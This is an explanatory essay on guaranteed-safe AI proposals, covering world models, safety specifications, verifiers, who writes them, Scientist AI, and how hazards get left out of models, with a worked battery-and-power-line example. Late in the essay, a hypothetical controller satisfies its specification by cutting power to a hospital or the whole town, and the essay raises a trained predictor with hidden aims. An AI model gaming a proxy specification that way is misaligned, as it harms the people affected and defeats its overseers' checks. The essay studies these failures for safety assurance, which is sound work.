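# Developer-chosen world models and specifications in guaranteed-safe AI proposals

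## What a guaranteed-safe AI proposal proves

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals in which an AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee, comparable to an engineer's figure for the chance that a bridge will fail. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically what may happen after each action of the AI system. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable. A verifier proves, or at least bounds, how far the system meets the specification in the world model. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the name in a 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which brought together several similar research programmes.

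The proposals grew out of dissatisfaction with testing. Developers mostly build an AI system first and then try it on a large number of cases. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, gave two reasons why this will not be enough for powerful systems. A system might behave well during testing and fail only later, and a system powerful enough to change its surroundings will soon be working in conditions that no test included. Ammann drew a comparison with civil engineering, saying that in the 1870s roughly a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now put a very low upper limit on a bridge's chance of collapsing over the next decade, provided that nobody loads it beyond its capacity.

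GS AI guarantees also have provisos of that sort, and most of them are in the world model, which the developer seeking approval may have written. A reviewer, such as a regulator or an independent expert, therefore has to know exactly what the verifier proved to decide how much to rely on the guarantee.

### Proof, assumption and formal verification

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from premises. Suppose a car's tank holds 40 litres and the car never burns more than 8 litres per 100 km. It follows that a full tank will take the car at least 500 km. If the tank leaks, a premise is false but the inference is still valid, so rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the leak.

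Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to engineered systems. Engineers describe a program, circuit or controller in a precise mathematical language, state a property it should have, and show that the property follows from the description. Katoen's lecture course *Model Checking* (2019) distinguishes two ways to do this. In deductive verification, people build a proof using a theorem prover, a program that checks each step. In model checking, an algorithm goes through the states the description permits, looking for one that breaks the property.

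A proof covers every case that the description allows, whereas a test covers only the case that somebody ran. This is why the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the innermost layer of software, which controls access to the hardware), say that testing can reveal bugs but only verification can establish their absence. Their proofs are among the strongest for any large piece of software, but they still rest on assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct. It also assumes that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, runs within its operating conditions, and has not been tampered with.

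Teachers of verification explain in the first lecture that a result is "only as good as the model of the system", in the words of RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness*. This limit is tighter for programs that act on physical things, which can fail even when the proof contains no mistake. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that a robot program that satisfies a correct specification can still act unsafely if the robot misjudges the state of its surroundings or an action has a different effect from the one modelled.

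### The definition in symbols

Appendix B of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines the three components precisely. It starts by representing the AI system as a policy, π, which is the rule the system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The definition is the same whether a large neural network or a short conventional program computes the policy.

The world model, m, predicts the consequences. An ordinary probabilistic model would return a single probability distribution over what happens next, such as a 30% chance of rain and a 70% chance of none. The world model in the definition returns a set of distributions, so it can represent uncertainty that nobody can honestly express as one number, usually called Knightian uncertainty. If one competent engineer puts the chance of an equipment failure at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 200, the modeller can include both figures and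 everything between them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann asks for modelling languages that can represent Knightian uncertainty alongside ordinary probability.

The specification, ψ, scores the policy π in the model m with a number between 0 and 1. If the specification is that the equipment never fails, an obvious score is the probability that it never fails. If m contains a set of distributions, the cautious score is the lowest probability any of them gives, so the two engineers' figures would give a score of 0.995, not 0.999.

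The verifier's task is to establish something about that score. In the plainest case it delivers a proof that

ψ(π, m) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the largest risk of violation that someone has decided to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues want the proof in the form of a certificate that others can audit. They also admit weaker results where a direct proof is out of reach, as long as these still give a quantitative guarantee.

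The inequality contains π, m, ψ and ε, but no term for the real world. It means that if events unfold in one of the ways m allows, the policy meets the specification with probability at least 1 − ε. Applying this guarantee to an actual power station requires assuming that the station behaves in one of those ways. The verifier cannot establish that assumption. Measurements, experiments and engineering experience provide evidence about it, but they seldom establish it to six decimal places.

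Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, suggested in the same interview that a guarantee for power infrastructure might put the chance of leaving the specified limits at one in a million. Suppose a reviewer accepts the proof completely but thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the model misdescribes the grid in some way that matters. The reviewer can then be sure only that the probability of safe operation is at least 0.95 × 0.999999, or just under 95%. Tightening the bound to one in a billion would barely raise that figure. The true probability may well be higher, since a system can stay safe even when its model is wrong, but the proof doesn't show how likely that is.

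The proposal's supporters acknowledge that its guarantees are conditional. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that the guarantees hold relative to the world model, that this model rests on assumptions, and that the benefit is that people can see and criticise those assumptions. This is a real advantage, because nobody can list the assumptions about the world that a developer makes when relying on testing.

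According to that interview, the world model in the definition is part of a gate around the AI system and is separate from any model of the world the system learned in training. The system proposes an action or a whole policy, the verifier checks the proposal against m and ψ, and only proposals whose risk falls below the threshold go through. The interview also describes a second safeguard that can follow the proof. Once a policy is running, a monitor can compare incoming observations with the world model's predictions and hand control to a more conservative backup when they diverge. This safeguard is not part of the core definition, and the paper's authors differ in how much weight they put on it.

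### Levels of world model and specification

World models can be anything from an opaque neural network to a set of physical equations, and Dalrymple and colleagues arrange them on a ladder according to how much safety each kind would give if someone managed to build it:

- Level 0: there is no explicit world model, and the assumptions about the world stay buried in the training data and the design of the AI system.
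- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the model.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models that human scientists have proposed.
- Level 3: the model consists of one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, which human experts in the field have audited in full.
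- Level 4: a formal proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws, so that whatever those laws permit, the model permits too.
- Level 5: the guarantee holds across all possible worlds, and no particular model is needed.

Level 5 would remove the conditional, but very few useful guarantees could hold without it. No controller can keep a power line below its limit in every possible world, since in some of them the town at the far end needs ten times the power the line can carry. Level 4 is a coherent goal for a small mechanical device but a remote one for anything that involves people. For most of the applications under discussion, the practical choice is between levels 1, 2 and 3, and so between models that people can read and models that they can only probe. Having an AI system write the model does not determine which kind results. *When the World Is the Test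 Suite* describes a case study by Ramani and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-5 usually produced formal models with correct syntax, but whether the models had the right meaning remained unresolved.

The ladder for specifications has eight levels. At level 0, nobody specifies anything. Higher levels require more explicit and thorough statements of what counts as safe. At level 7, the specification encodes everything that humans might want in all contexts, which no one knows how to write. Even a modest rule can be hard to specify, as in Goldhaber's example of a self-driving car that must not cross a double yellow line. A driver would cross the line to avoid a person in the road, so a specification without that exception forbids the safer action, and one with it has to define the exception.

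By the paper's definition, an approach at level 0 on either ladder is not GS AI, because it lacks a required component. An approach at level 1 or higher on both ladders can qualify if its verifier provides a quantitative guarantee. The term "GS AI" can cover both a proof about an unreadable simulator and a proof about a causal model that experts have audited line by line, so a reviewer learns little from the term alone.

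A third ladder ranks verifiers. In an earlier version of its programme thesis, ARIA placed part of its planned work at levels 7 to 9. This range includes sound bounds, which can overstate the risk inside the model but never understate it. It also includes estimates backed by adversarial training that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of growing computation. A higher-level verifier makes the statement about m more certain but doesn't improve m, so a project could combine a top-level verifier with a level 1 world model.

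### A related proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro, who both later co-wrote the GS AI paper, had made a similar argument the year before in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Their proposal is built from provably compliant systems, which are hardware, software or social arrangements that provably meet a formal specification. Software would carry a proof of its own compliance, and secure hardware would check that proof before running the software. A DNA synthesis machine, for instance, would not operate without a proof of safety. They compare this to drug approval, except that hardware would enforce the requirement.

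Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are enormously hard to find. A checker for Metamath, a formal language that can express nearly all of mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. An AI system that nobody trusts can therefore search for the proof, as long as people trust the checker. Writing the specification is the only step that Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to do, with AI assistance.

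Tegmark and Omohundro also claim more for proof than GS AI needs. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that, since computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a powerful adversary may find it. This works for a computer whose formal description is complete. In a physical setting known only through axioms, a missing proof means only that the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, which may not be the actual one. A proof covers the actual world only if the axioms are true of it. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this gap, and their list of open problems includes bounding the error when a mathematical description stands in for a physical device and building sensors of provable accuracy.

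AI systems find proofs far more readily than they did three years ago, so the difficulty now lies in how people choose the premises. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans will have to audit carefully.

### A battery on a power line

ARIA lists energy dispatch and grid modelling as possible applications, and a simplified example from that field can be verified by hand. A town gets its electricity over one line rated at 100 megawatts (MW), but on some days demand exceeds that. An AI controller decides when to discharge a battery at the town's end of the line. The line does not have to carry what the battery supplies, so the flow on the line equals demand minus discharge.

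The world model m consists of these assumptions:

- Demand never exceeds 110 MW.
- Demand exceeds 100 MW for at most 6 hours in any day.
- The battery starts each day with 60 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy, and delivers whatever the controller asks for, up to 20 MW, until it is empty.

The model allows any daily demand pattern within the limits and assigns no probabilities to these patterns, so m contains every probability distribution over them. The specification is that the flow never exceeds 100 MW during the day, and ψ is the lowest probability of meeting it across all those distributions. The policy π discharges the battery to supply exactly the demand above 100 MW and otherwise leaves it idle.

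Write d for demand at a given moment and b for discharge, both in MW. The policy sets b = d − 100 when d is above 100, and b = 0 when it is not. Since d is at most 110, b is at most 10, which is within the 20 MW that the battery can deliver. Discharge happens only while demand exceeds 100 MW, for at most 6 hours a day, so the energy used in a day is at most

10 MW × 6 h = 60 MWh

The battery started with 60 MWh, so it cannot run out while the town still needs it. The flow is therefore 100 MW whenever demand is above 100 MW and equals demand the rest of the time, so it never exceeds 100 MW. This argument holds for every permitted pattern, so ψ(π, m) = 1. It also applies the next day, because the battery starts every day with 60 MWh.

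The proof is valid, and a reviewer can check it in a minute or two. The battery could deliver twice the maximum power the policy requires, but on the worst permitted day the policy uses all of the battery's stored energy.

If the model allowed for longer peaks, the guarantee would become a probability. Suppose the chance that demand stays above 100 MW for longer than 6 hours is at most 1 in 1,000 on any given day. The same proof then gives a probability of at least 0.999 for one day. Over a year of independent days, the bound drops to 0.999^365, or about 0.69. Such a figure means little without the period it covers, and the independence of the days is another assumption about the world.

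The proof leaves out some properties of real lines and batteries. A line's safe flow depends largely on how hot its conductors get, so on a hot, windless day it may be only 95 MW. The controller would still hold the line at 100 MW for hours and satisfy the specification throughout. Batteries also lose capacity with age. If the battery yields only 57 MWh, it runs out 5 hours and 42 minutes into the peak on the worst permitted day, and the line carries 110 MW for the last 18 minutes. The model also assumes that the battery has 60 MWh each morning, without accounting for how it recharges. Recharging over the same line during the other 18 hours would add an average of 3.3 MW even before losses, enough to push the flow past 100 MW on a day when demand outside the peak stays at 98 MW. A battery fire wouldn't violate the specification either, as long as the flow stayed at or below 100 MW.

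## Who writes the world model and the specification

Someone chose those three assumptions for the battery model and limited the specification to the flow on the line. The definition of GS AI is the same whether that was a regulator, a committee of engineers, a language model or the firm that wants its controller approved. The difference matters a great deal to a reviewer, because a valid proof does not show what the writer left out of the model or specification, or why.

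### Authorship in the proposals

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of demonstrating safety above some threshold of risk or capability. A firm with that burden will normally write the demonstration, including its premises. This is in tension with the first condition in their definition, that the specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Such criteria might take the form of a societal risk curve, which sets how many accidents of each size people will tolerate per year.

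The public can set the tolerable risk, ε, and the developer can show that its system stays below it, but this leaves most of the specification open. Suppose a public body rules that a grid controller may cause at most one serious accident in 10,000 years of operation. Someone must still decide that a serious accident means a flow above 100 MW, and which events the world model allows.

The definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. The specification itself determines which effects are relevant. If ψ covers only the flow on the line, a battery fire that doesn't change the flow is irrelevant, and a model can omit it and still meet the condition.

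Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch eight applications, from self-driving cars to stabilising the climate, with a specification and a world model for each. In the car example, domain experts encode part of the world model. In the example about replacing old software, stakeholders work with an AI system on the specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues don't say who would write the specification or the world model for the other six.

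Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis machines divides this work more cleanly. Answering a critic, Omohundro explained that the proposal assumes a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, and that nobody was proposing to judge automatically which sequences are safe for humans. The machine only has to be unable to make anything that is not on the list. The board, rather than the manufacturer, would write the part of ψ that requires biological judgement. The manufacturer would probably still write the model of the machine, including the ways somebody might tamper with it.

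ARIA's plans changed more than once. Under its 2024 thesis, which Dalrymple wrote, the programme would build a gate of the kind described earlier, called a "gatekeeper". AI systems near human level would help to draft the mathematical models under the supervision of human domain experts. Teams of people would then audit the models, because the rest of the certification would depend on them. The models were to include all the causal pathways by which a particular deployment might cause harm. The experts could work for the developer, the grid operator or neither, and an outsider's protection depends a good deal on who employs them.

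In November 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's machine-learning strand, shortly before applications for its second phase closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the skills the strand was meant to develop now seemed likely to emerge without it. The programme would instead widen its toolkit beyond assurance for the control of physical systems to include software, hardware and other fields. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

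Ammann, who wrote the new thesis of May 2026 as programme director, put the money moved to the toolkit at £18 million. A second change in the thesis matters more for who writes the models. The programme had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann now judges timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. An agreement on gatekeepers might have included rules about who writes and audits the models, but the open-source toolkit comes with none, so a firm using it can model whatever it likes.

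The 2026 thesis nevertheless pays close attention to where specifications come from, partly because, as Ammann remarks, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. Specifications also contain choices about how much risk is acceptable and whose preferences are set aside. The programme supports research on how the people affected could deliberate over these choices, and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences when these are only partly known. Success would mean specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This is still a research aim, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Until somebody achieves it, the developer remains the most likely author of the specifications.

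### The worry as an argument

The reason for minding about this can be set out in four steps:

1. A guarantee covers only what m and ψ represent.
2. The developer chooses m and ψ.
3. The developer gains from approval, and knows more than the reviewer does.
4. So an interested party decides what the guarantee covers.

The opening premise follows almost directly from the inequality ψ(π, m) ≥ 1 − ε, though "represent" needs some care because a model can cover a cause that it never names. The guarantee for the battery holds through a heatwave, a cup final or the opening of a new factory, as long as demand stays within the model's limits. The model has to allow for a cause's effect, and it does not allow for a drop in the line's safe limit.

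A guarantee also covers only part of a system's safety. The run-time monitor described earlier may catch an event that the model excludes, depending on what it measures. If it compares only predicted and observed flow, it will not detect the conductors overheating at exactly 100 MW.

The claim that the developer chooses m and ψ holds only under some arrangements. It is partly false for the DNA machine with a biosafety board's list, and most clearly true when a firm's own engineers write the model by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues consider handwriting the model feasible when the surroundings are known or controllable, as for some aircraft controllers, and they expect handwritten models to give the best understanding of the assumptions. For systems that deal directly with human users, the economy or a fragile ecosystem, they think that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model,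 and that machine learning or another automatic method will have to produce it. If so, the argument may seem not to apply, since nobody at the firm would deliberately choose which hazards to include.

### Learned world models

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes one of the most automated approaches. Agents would learn a world model while they act and verify their behaviour against it as they learn. The specification can come from the user, or a language model can generate it from the agent's experience. The verifier would work as part of the agent and is "no longer an external auditor".

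In one of Delgrange's examples, a delivery robot trains mainly in a warehouse's central corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut that promises a high reward. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that the robot has never encountered drive through it. The choice of where to train the robot left forklifts out of the model, although nobody decided to exclude them. Delgrange proposes that the agent keep estimating how reliable its model is in each region, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. If the estimates are good, they reveal the gap, which a handwritten model usually doesn't. In another example, a blocked corridor makes part of the specification impossible to satisfy, and the language model revises the specification. A reviewer who approved the original would then be relying on a text that has since changed.

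Scientist AI is a more developed attempt to have the modelling done by something with no stake in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a system that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for its central component, the predictor.

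The designers start from a prior, P₀, which is a probability distribution over causal models of the world before any evidence comes in. They intend it to be broad and neutral, for instance by favouring models with shorter descriptions. Software then turns raw text into a dataset, Dₙ, and labels each record either as a direct observation or as a claim that someone made. A web page asserting that the Earth is flat enters as the fact that its author asserted this. Training pushes the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior,

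Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

which is the prior updated on the dataset. No part of the training may reward or select a predictor for what happens in the world after someone uses its answers, and in that sense the predictor is disinterested. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail asks the predictor how far the release would raise the odds of a specified harmful event, H, compared with saying nothing. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

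The central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two factors. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, at the start of training, in any group of predictors that fit the training objective about equally well. The second is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training steers towards that pattern. They add that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

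For a developer with a battery to sell, the predictor would draw on whatever its dataset contains about power lines and batteries, which could well include hot conductors and battery fires. Nobody would need to remember to add these hazards, and leaving out a well-documented one would take deliberate work. The claim that the developer chooses m therefore becomes much weaker for hazards that the literature describes. Several choices remain, however, and some matter a great deal.

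The prior matters most where evidence is thin. Suppose a possible fault in the battery's control electronics would stop the battery from discharging on one day in 1,000. One designer assigns the fault a prior probability of 1 in 100, and another assigns it 1 in 10,000. The dataset contains 1,000 days without a failure, which has a probability of 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, if the fault exists, and 1 if it does not. The first designer's posterior is therefore about 1 in 270 and the second's is about 1 in 27,000. Both updated correctly, but their probabilities still differ by a factor of about 100, as they did at the start. A longer record without failures would lower both probabilities but leave their ratio about the same. A general preference for short descriptions makes it harder to tune the prior to one fault, but the prior still affects the result.

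Developers also choose the dataset. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has selected the data to bring about a particular effect. They believe such selection would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they exclude it from their analysis, along with priors engineered for the same purpose. But a dataset can be lopsided without anyone intending it. For example, a firm whose batteries have all operated in mild climates will supply records only from mild climates. The theorem also defines a predictor's danger by its expected harm under Pₙ, so a hazard that the posterior omits does not make a predictor dangerous in the theorem's sense. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not settle whether Pₙ adequately accounts for the relevant hazards. The theorems instead address the concern that training might produce a predictor with hidden aims.

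The designers also choose what the predictor is asked. It may assign a substantial probability to a battery fire, but the guardrail checks only the probability of H, the harm that the designers specify. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot, with H defined as severe mental-health harm to some number of initially healthy users. They chose it to show how many coordinated errors such a harm would require, and did not offer it as a finished specification. If used as one, it would leave out people who were already ill when they began using the chatbot, who are presumably a large share of its users.

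The designers also set the threshold, measured in log-odds. If the chance of H is 1 in 10,000 when an answer is withheld and 2 in 10,000 when it is released, releasing it raises the log-odds by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block that answer, while one with a threshold of 1 would allow it.

Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult normative question, and say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect H is tolerable because it affects the guardrail and the safety analysis but not the predictor's beliefs. This is an advantage over a handwritten model, because a reviewer with access to the predictor could ask about battery fires even if the developer never had. A handwritten model with no variable for fire could not answer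 that question. Scientist AI thus takes much of the choice of m away from the developer, but leaves the developer nearly as much choice over ψ as before.

### Interest, knowledge and intent

A developer wants its system approved, but it also has reasons to make the world model accurate. If a supplier's controller overheats a power line in its first summer, the supplier will face claims for damages and lose customers, so it has reason to model hot weather. These reasons get weaker when the harm falls on strangers, takes years to appear, is hard to trace to its source, or is too large for the firm to pay for. The catastrophes that motivate much of the work on GS AI are harms of this last kind.

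Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a costly safety measure creates an incentive to cut corners. They hope that GS AI will weaken this incentive, because once people have worked out a good specification, verifying the next system against it should cost much less. Sharing a specification among many firms would also make it harder for any one firm to tailor it to its own product. But if the shared specification omits a hazard, every firm's guarantee will omit it too.

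A developer knows its own system better than a reviewer does, including the tests that went badly and the designs it abandoned, but it may know much less about the place where the system will work. For example, the company that owns a power line understands its conductors better than an AI firm does. An engineer from that company who reviewed the world model might notice within minutes that it leaves out temperature, which nobody at the AI firm had thought of.

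That example shows why deliberate choice is worth separating from honest oversight. Three engineers might each write the battery model with a fixed limit of 100 MW. The first knows that hot conductors can safely carry less, but keeps quiet because approval is at stake. The second has never heard of the problem. The third suspects it and finds reasons not to commission the study that would confirm it. Their models and proofs are identical. When a language model drafts the equations and a busy team signs them off, it is possible that no person ever considered temperature.

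The argument applies to all of these cases because it depends on who was in a position to decide and doesn't assume bad faith. Intent does matter for what a reviewer should do next. The threat of a penalty for concealment may change how the engineer who kept quiet behaves, and perhaps the one who avoided the study. It doesn't help the engineer who didn't know and needed a colleague with experience of power lines, and a reviewer who looks only for dishonesty will approve that engineer's model.

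### The reply from explicitness

Supporters of GS AI can accept much of this and still answer that their approach is the best available protection against it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that in other safety-critical industries, a probabilistic safety assessment requires the developer to state every assumption behind its conclusion that the system meets the required level of risk. Regulators and the public can then challenge any assumption they find unacceptable. GS AI would allow the same oversight of AI, which is not possible when a firm specifies, trains and evaluates its systems by opaque or secret procedures. Dalrymple and colleagues add that parties who distrust one another could all check a certificate against a specification that each can audit, and they compare this to the role of verification in nuclear treaties.

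The reply succeeds for assumptions that somebody has written down. The battery model includes the assumption that demand never exceeds 110 MW. A reviewer can ask for ten years of demand records, and a single reading of 112 MW would refute it. If the developer had only tested the controller, it might never have stated a maximum for the reviewer to check.

A reviewer needs access to the world model and must be able to read it, which rules out a black-box simulator. Ammann expects some applications to have proprietary or sensitive components, and wants research on certificates that third parties can check without receiving sensitive information. If that information included the world model, outsiders would receive the proof without the assumptions they need to challenge.

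An omission is harder to challenge than a stated value, even in a model that everyone can read. A reviewer can dispute the figure of 110 MW with evidence about that one quantity, but to dispute an omission, they must first think of the missing hazard and then show that it could happen here, perhaps with data that only the developer holds. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted the developer to carry the burden of demonstration, and an omission shifts part of it to the reviewer.

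A reviewer can find some omissions by checking the model's assumptions. The battery model treats the line's limit as a constant, and a reviewer who checks whether each constant really is constant will soon notice that the limit depends on the weather. The same check would not reveal that the model leaves out fire. Suppose the battery catches fire at eleven at night, after the evening peak. The day's demand was within its bounds, and the battery began the day with 60 MWh and delivered everything the controller requested. The reviewer could confirm each of the model's assumptions for that day without ever considering fire.

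Explicitness still helps someone who already has a list of hazards from elsewhere, though it does not provide that list. A formal model has a definite set of variables, so that person can quickly establish that fire is not among them. Doing so from a thousand pages of test reports would take much longer.

### The reply that every method assumes something

The other main reply originally answered a different objection, that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that objection in three ways.

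They note first that a model can include uncertainty about itself. Write δ for the largest chance that the model is wrong in any one step. If a proof shows that a policy meets the specification in the model over n steps, the policy should meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − δ)^n

For a controller that acts once an hour for a year, n is 8,760. The bound is about 0.92 if δ is one in 100,000, and about 0.99 if δ is one in a million. The calculation is sound, but someone has to supply δ, which measures the effect of all the model's errors, including those its author did not anticipate. If the developer supplies it, the concern about authorship applies to δ instead of the model.

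The next answer is that accurate world models must be possible, because many of the most alarming scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and such a system would need an accurate grasp of the world. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it is less reassuring to a reviewer, who needs a model that the developer has written down and submitted, not one that exists somewhere in a network's weights.

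Any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be false. A world model only makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

This answers the objection that GS AI should be rejected merely because it has assumptions. Testing has them too, chiefly that conditions in use will resemble those in the test, and a developer who picks the tests can pick convenient ones. The four-step argument, however, concerns who selects the assumptions and whether outsiders would notice a missing one, and methods can differ on both points.

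Unlike a proof, a test on real equipment includes physical effects that nobody wrote down. If engineers run the battery controller through a hot, windless afternoon, the conductors heat up whether or not any model has a variable for temperature, and anyone with a thermometer can measure it. A proof about the battery model would miss the heating. But it would cover the day with six hours at 110 MW, which might never occur during the trial.

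## Hazards left out of the model

The heat in the conductors is an omitted hazard, meaning a real way of causing harm that the world model cannot represent or that the specification does not forbid. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, similarly distinguishes a "model gap" from a "requirement gap", and argues that nobody can generally certify either gap as closed in an open system that keeps changing. Hazards can be omitted in at least seven ways, and the battery on the power line can illustrate all of them.

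### Seven ways to omit a hazard

The simplest way for a model to leave out a hazard is to have no variable for it. The battery model describes demand, discharge and stored energy, but not voltage. No proof about the model can therefore rule out the voltage at the town's end of the line dropping far enough to damage motors.

Heat is a slightly different case, because the model does contain the line's limit and the mistake is to hold it constant at 100 MW. When the real limit drops to 95 MW, the verified policy overloads the line by 5 MW, for as long as six hours on the worst permitted day. Lowering the policy's target to 95 MW does not rescue the guarantee. With demand at 110 MW the battery would have to supply 15 MW, and over six hours that comes to

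15 MW × 6 h = 90 MWh

while the battery holds 60 MWh. No way of discharging this battery would keep the line within its limit on such a day. A developer who put temperature into the model would discover that the town needs a battery at least half as large again.

A model can also lack an action. The controller in the battery model can only discharge the battery, but the real battery must also recharge. Suppose a separate, unverified timer handles the charging. If it starts charging at 20 MW while demand is 95 MW, the line carries 115 MW. A model may also include an action but omit one of its side effects. Discharging wears out the cells, so the verified policy gradually reduces the storage capacity that its proof assumes.

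Some models can represent an event but give it probability zero. The battery model has a quantity for the power that the battery delivers, and assumes that this always equals what the controller asks for until the battery is empty. A stuck switch that stops delivery at the peak therefore has probability zero in every distribution the model contains. If the model learns from data, a zero of this kind is permanent. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after data D as

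P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

If the prior probability P(H) is zero, the posterior probability of H is also zero for any data to which the model assigns nonzero probability. An engineer could report stuck switches every week, and the probability of H would stay at zero.

A guarantee's time horizon can be too short. If the town's highest demand is 104 MW now and grows by 2% a year, it will pass 110 MW after three years, which a guarantee for the first year does not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues see some merit in short horizons, where an operator runs a system for a fixed period, then shuts it down or moves it to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. This makes each proof easier and more dependable, and it works well for rising demand because the next verification can use newer records. It works less well for harm that begins within the period but appears later. Conductors lose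 a little strength each time they overheat, so a line may come down years after the overheating that weakened it. A series of one-day guarantees could miss this even if the model included temperature.

A developer can exclude a hazard openly, for example by stating that the guarantee holds only when the air is below 30 °C or when no repair crew is at work. This is the most honest kind of omission, since a reviewer can read it. But the temperature will sometimes exceed 30 °C, and the controller may still be running when it does, so safety depends heavily on what the system has to do once the condition fails. In the self-driving car that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a backup system then takes over and keeps to a smaller specification that relies on weaker assumptions. Without some arrangement of this sort, the stated condition limits what the developer promises but doesn't reduce the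 town's risk.

The seventh way is to model an outcome but not forbid it. Suppose the controller may disconnect customers, and write c for the demand it cuts off, so that the flow on the line is d − b − c. When the ageing battery, which yields 57 MWh, runs out 18 minutes before the end of the worst peak, the controller must shed 10 MW. If a hospital and the streets around it draw 10 MW, cutting them off keeps the flow at exactly 100 MW and satisfies the specification. Disconnecting the entire town would also satisfy it, because ψ depends only on the flow. Modelling the hospital in more detail would not change either result.

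In one respect this is worse than a missing variable. A controller without temperature data has no tendency to seek out hot days, but a controller that optimises for ψ has an incentive to disconnect somebody, and the hospital may be the easiest large load to switch off. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A stand-in for harm may track real harm closely in ordinary circumstances but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate before anyone can rely on it with such a system.

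Designers can deal with this case by adding a rule that the hospital must keep its power, but that rule can conflict with the limit on the line. For the self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", in which designers must rank the rules to determine which the system should break first.

### Putting a number on the omissions

Since nobody can list every omission, a developer might try to bound their total effect with the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − δ)^n, where δ is the largest chance of a model error in any one of n steps. For a year of hourly decisions, a δ of one in a million kept the bound at about 0.99, but a δ of one in 10,000 gives

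0.9999^8760 ≈ 0.42

A model with that error rate would be wrong for less than one hour in an average year, but the guarantee is still more likely to fail than to hold.

The formula multiplies the probabilities that the model is right in each hour, given that it was right in all earlier hours. It assumes that each of these probabilities is at least 1 − δ. If δ instead bounds the chance of an error in each hour taken separately, and nothing is known about how the errors are related, the guaranteed lower bound is only 1 − nδ. The difference is small when δ is one in a million, but when δ is one in 10,000, the bound falls from 0.42 to 0.12.

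Even with this settled, the formula works much better for faults that strike at random from hour to hour, such as a failing sensor, than for errors that persist. Hot weather, for example, comes in long spells. If the line's real limit is below 100 MW for 40 hours in a typical year, δ averages about 0.0046 and the bound is practically zero. The formula is even less suited to an error present from the start. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the line's rating was copied wrongly. If the rating is right in the first hour, it is right in every other hour, so the chance that it is right all year is 0.95. The formula would apply the 5% again every hour and give a lower bound of almost zero, which is valid but too low for a reviewer to use.

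Whoever supplies δ must also show evidence for it. Dalrymple and colleagues say only that "we have reason to believe" the figure. A developer would probably use operating records. If the model makes no error in N hours, and the hours are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that δ is below about 3/N. Three and a half years of faultless operation, or roughly 30,000 hours, would therefore support a δ of one in 10,000. Supporting a δ of one in a million would take three million hours, which is 342 years at one site or about three and a half years at a hundred sites. For the result to apply to the next customer's site, the hundred sites would also have to resemble it in every way that matters.

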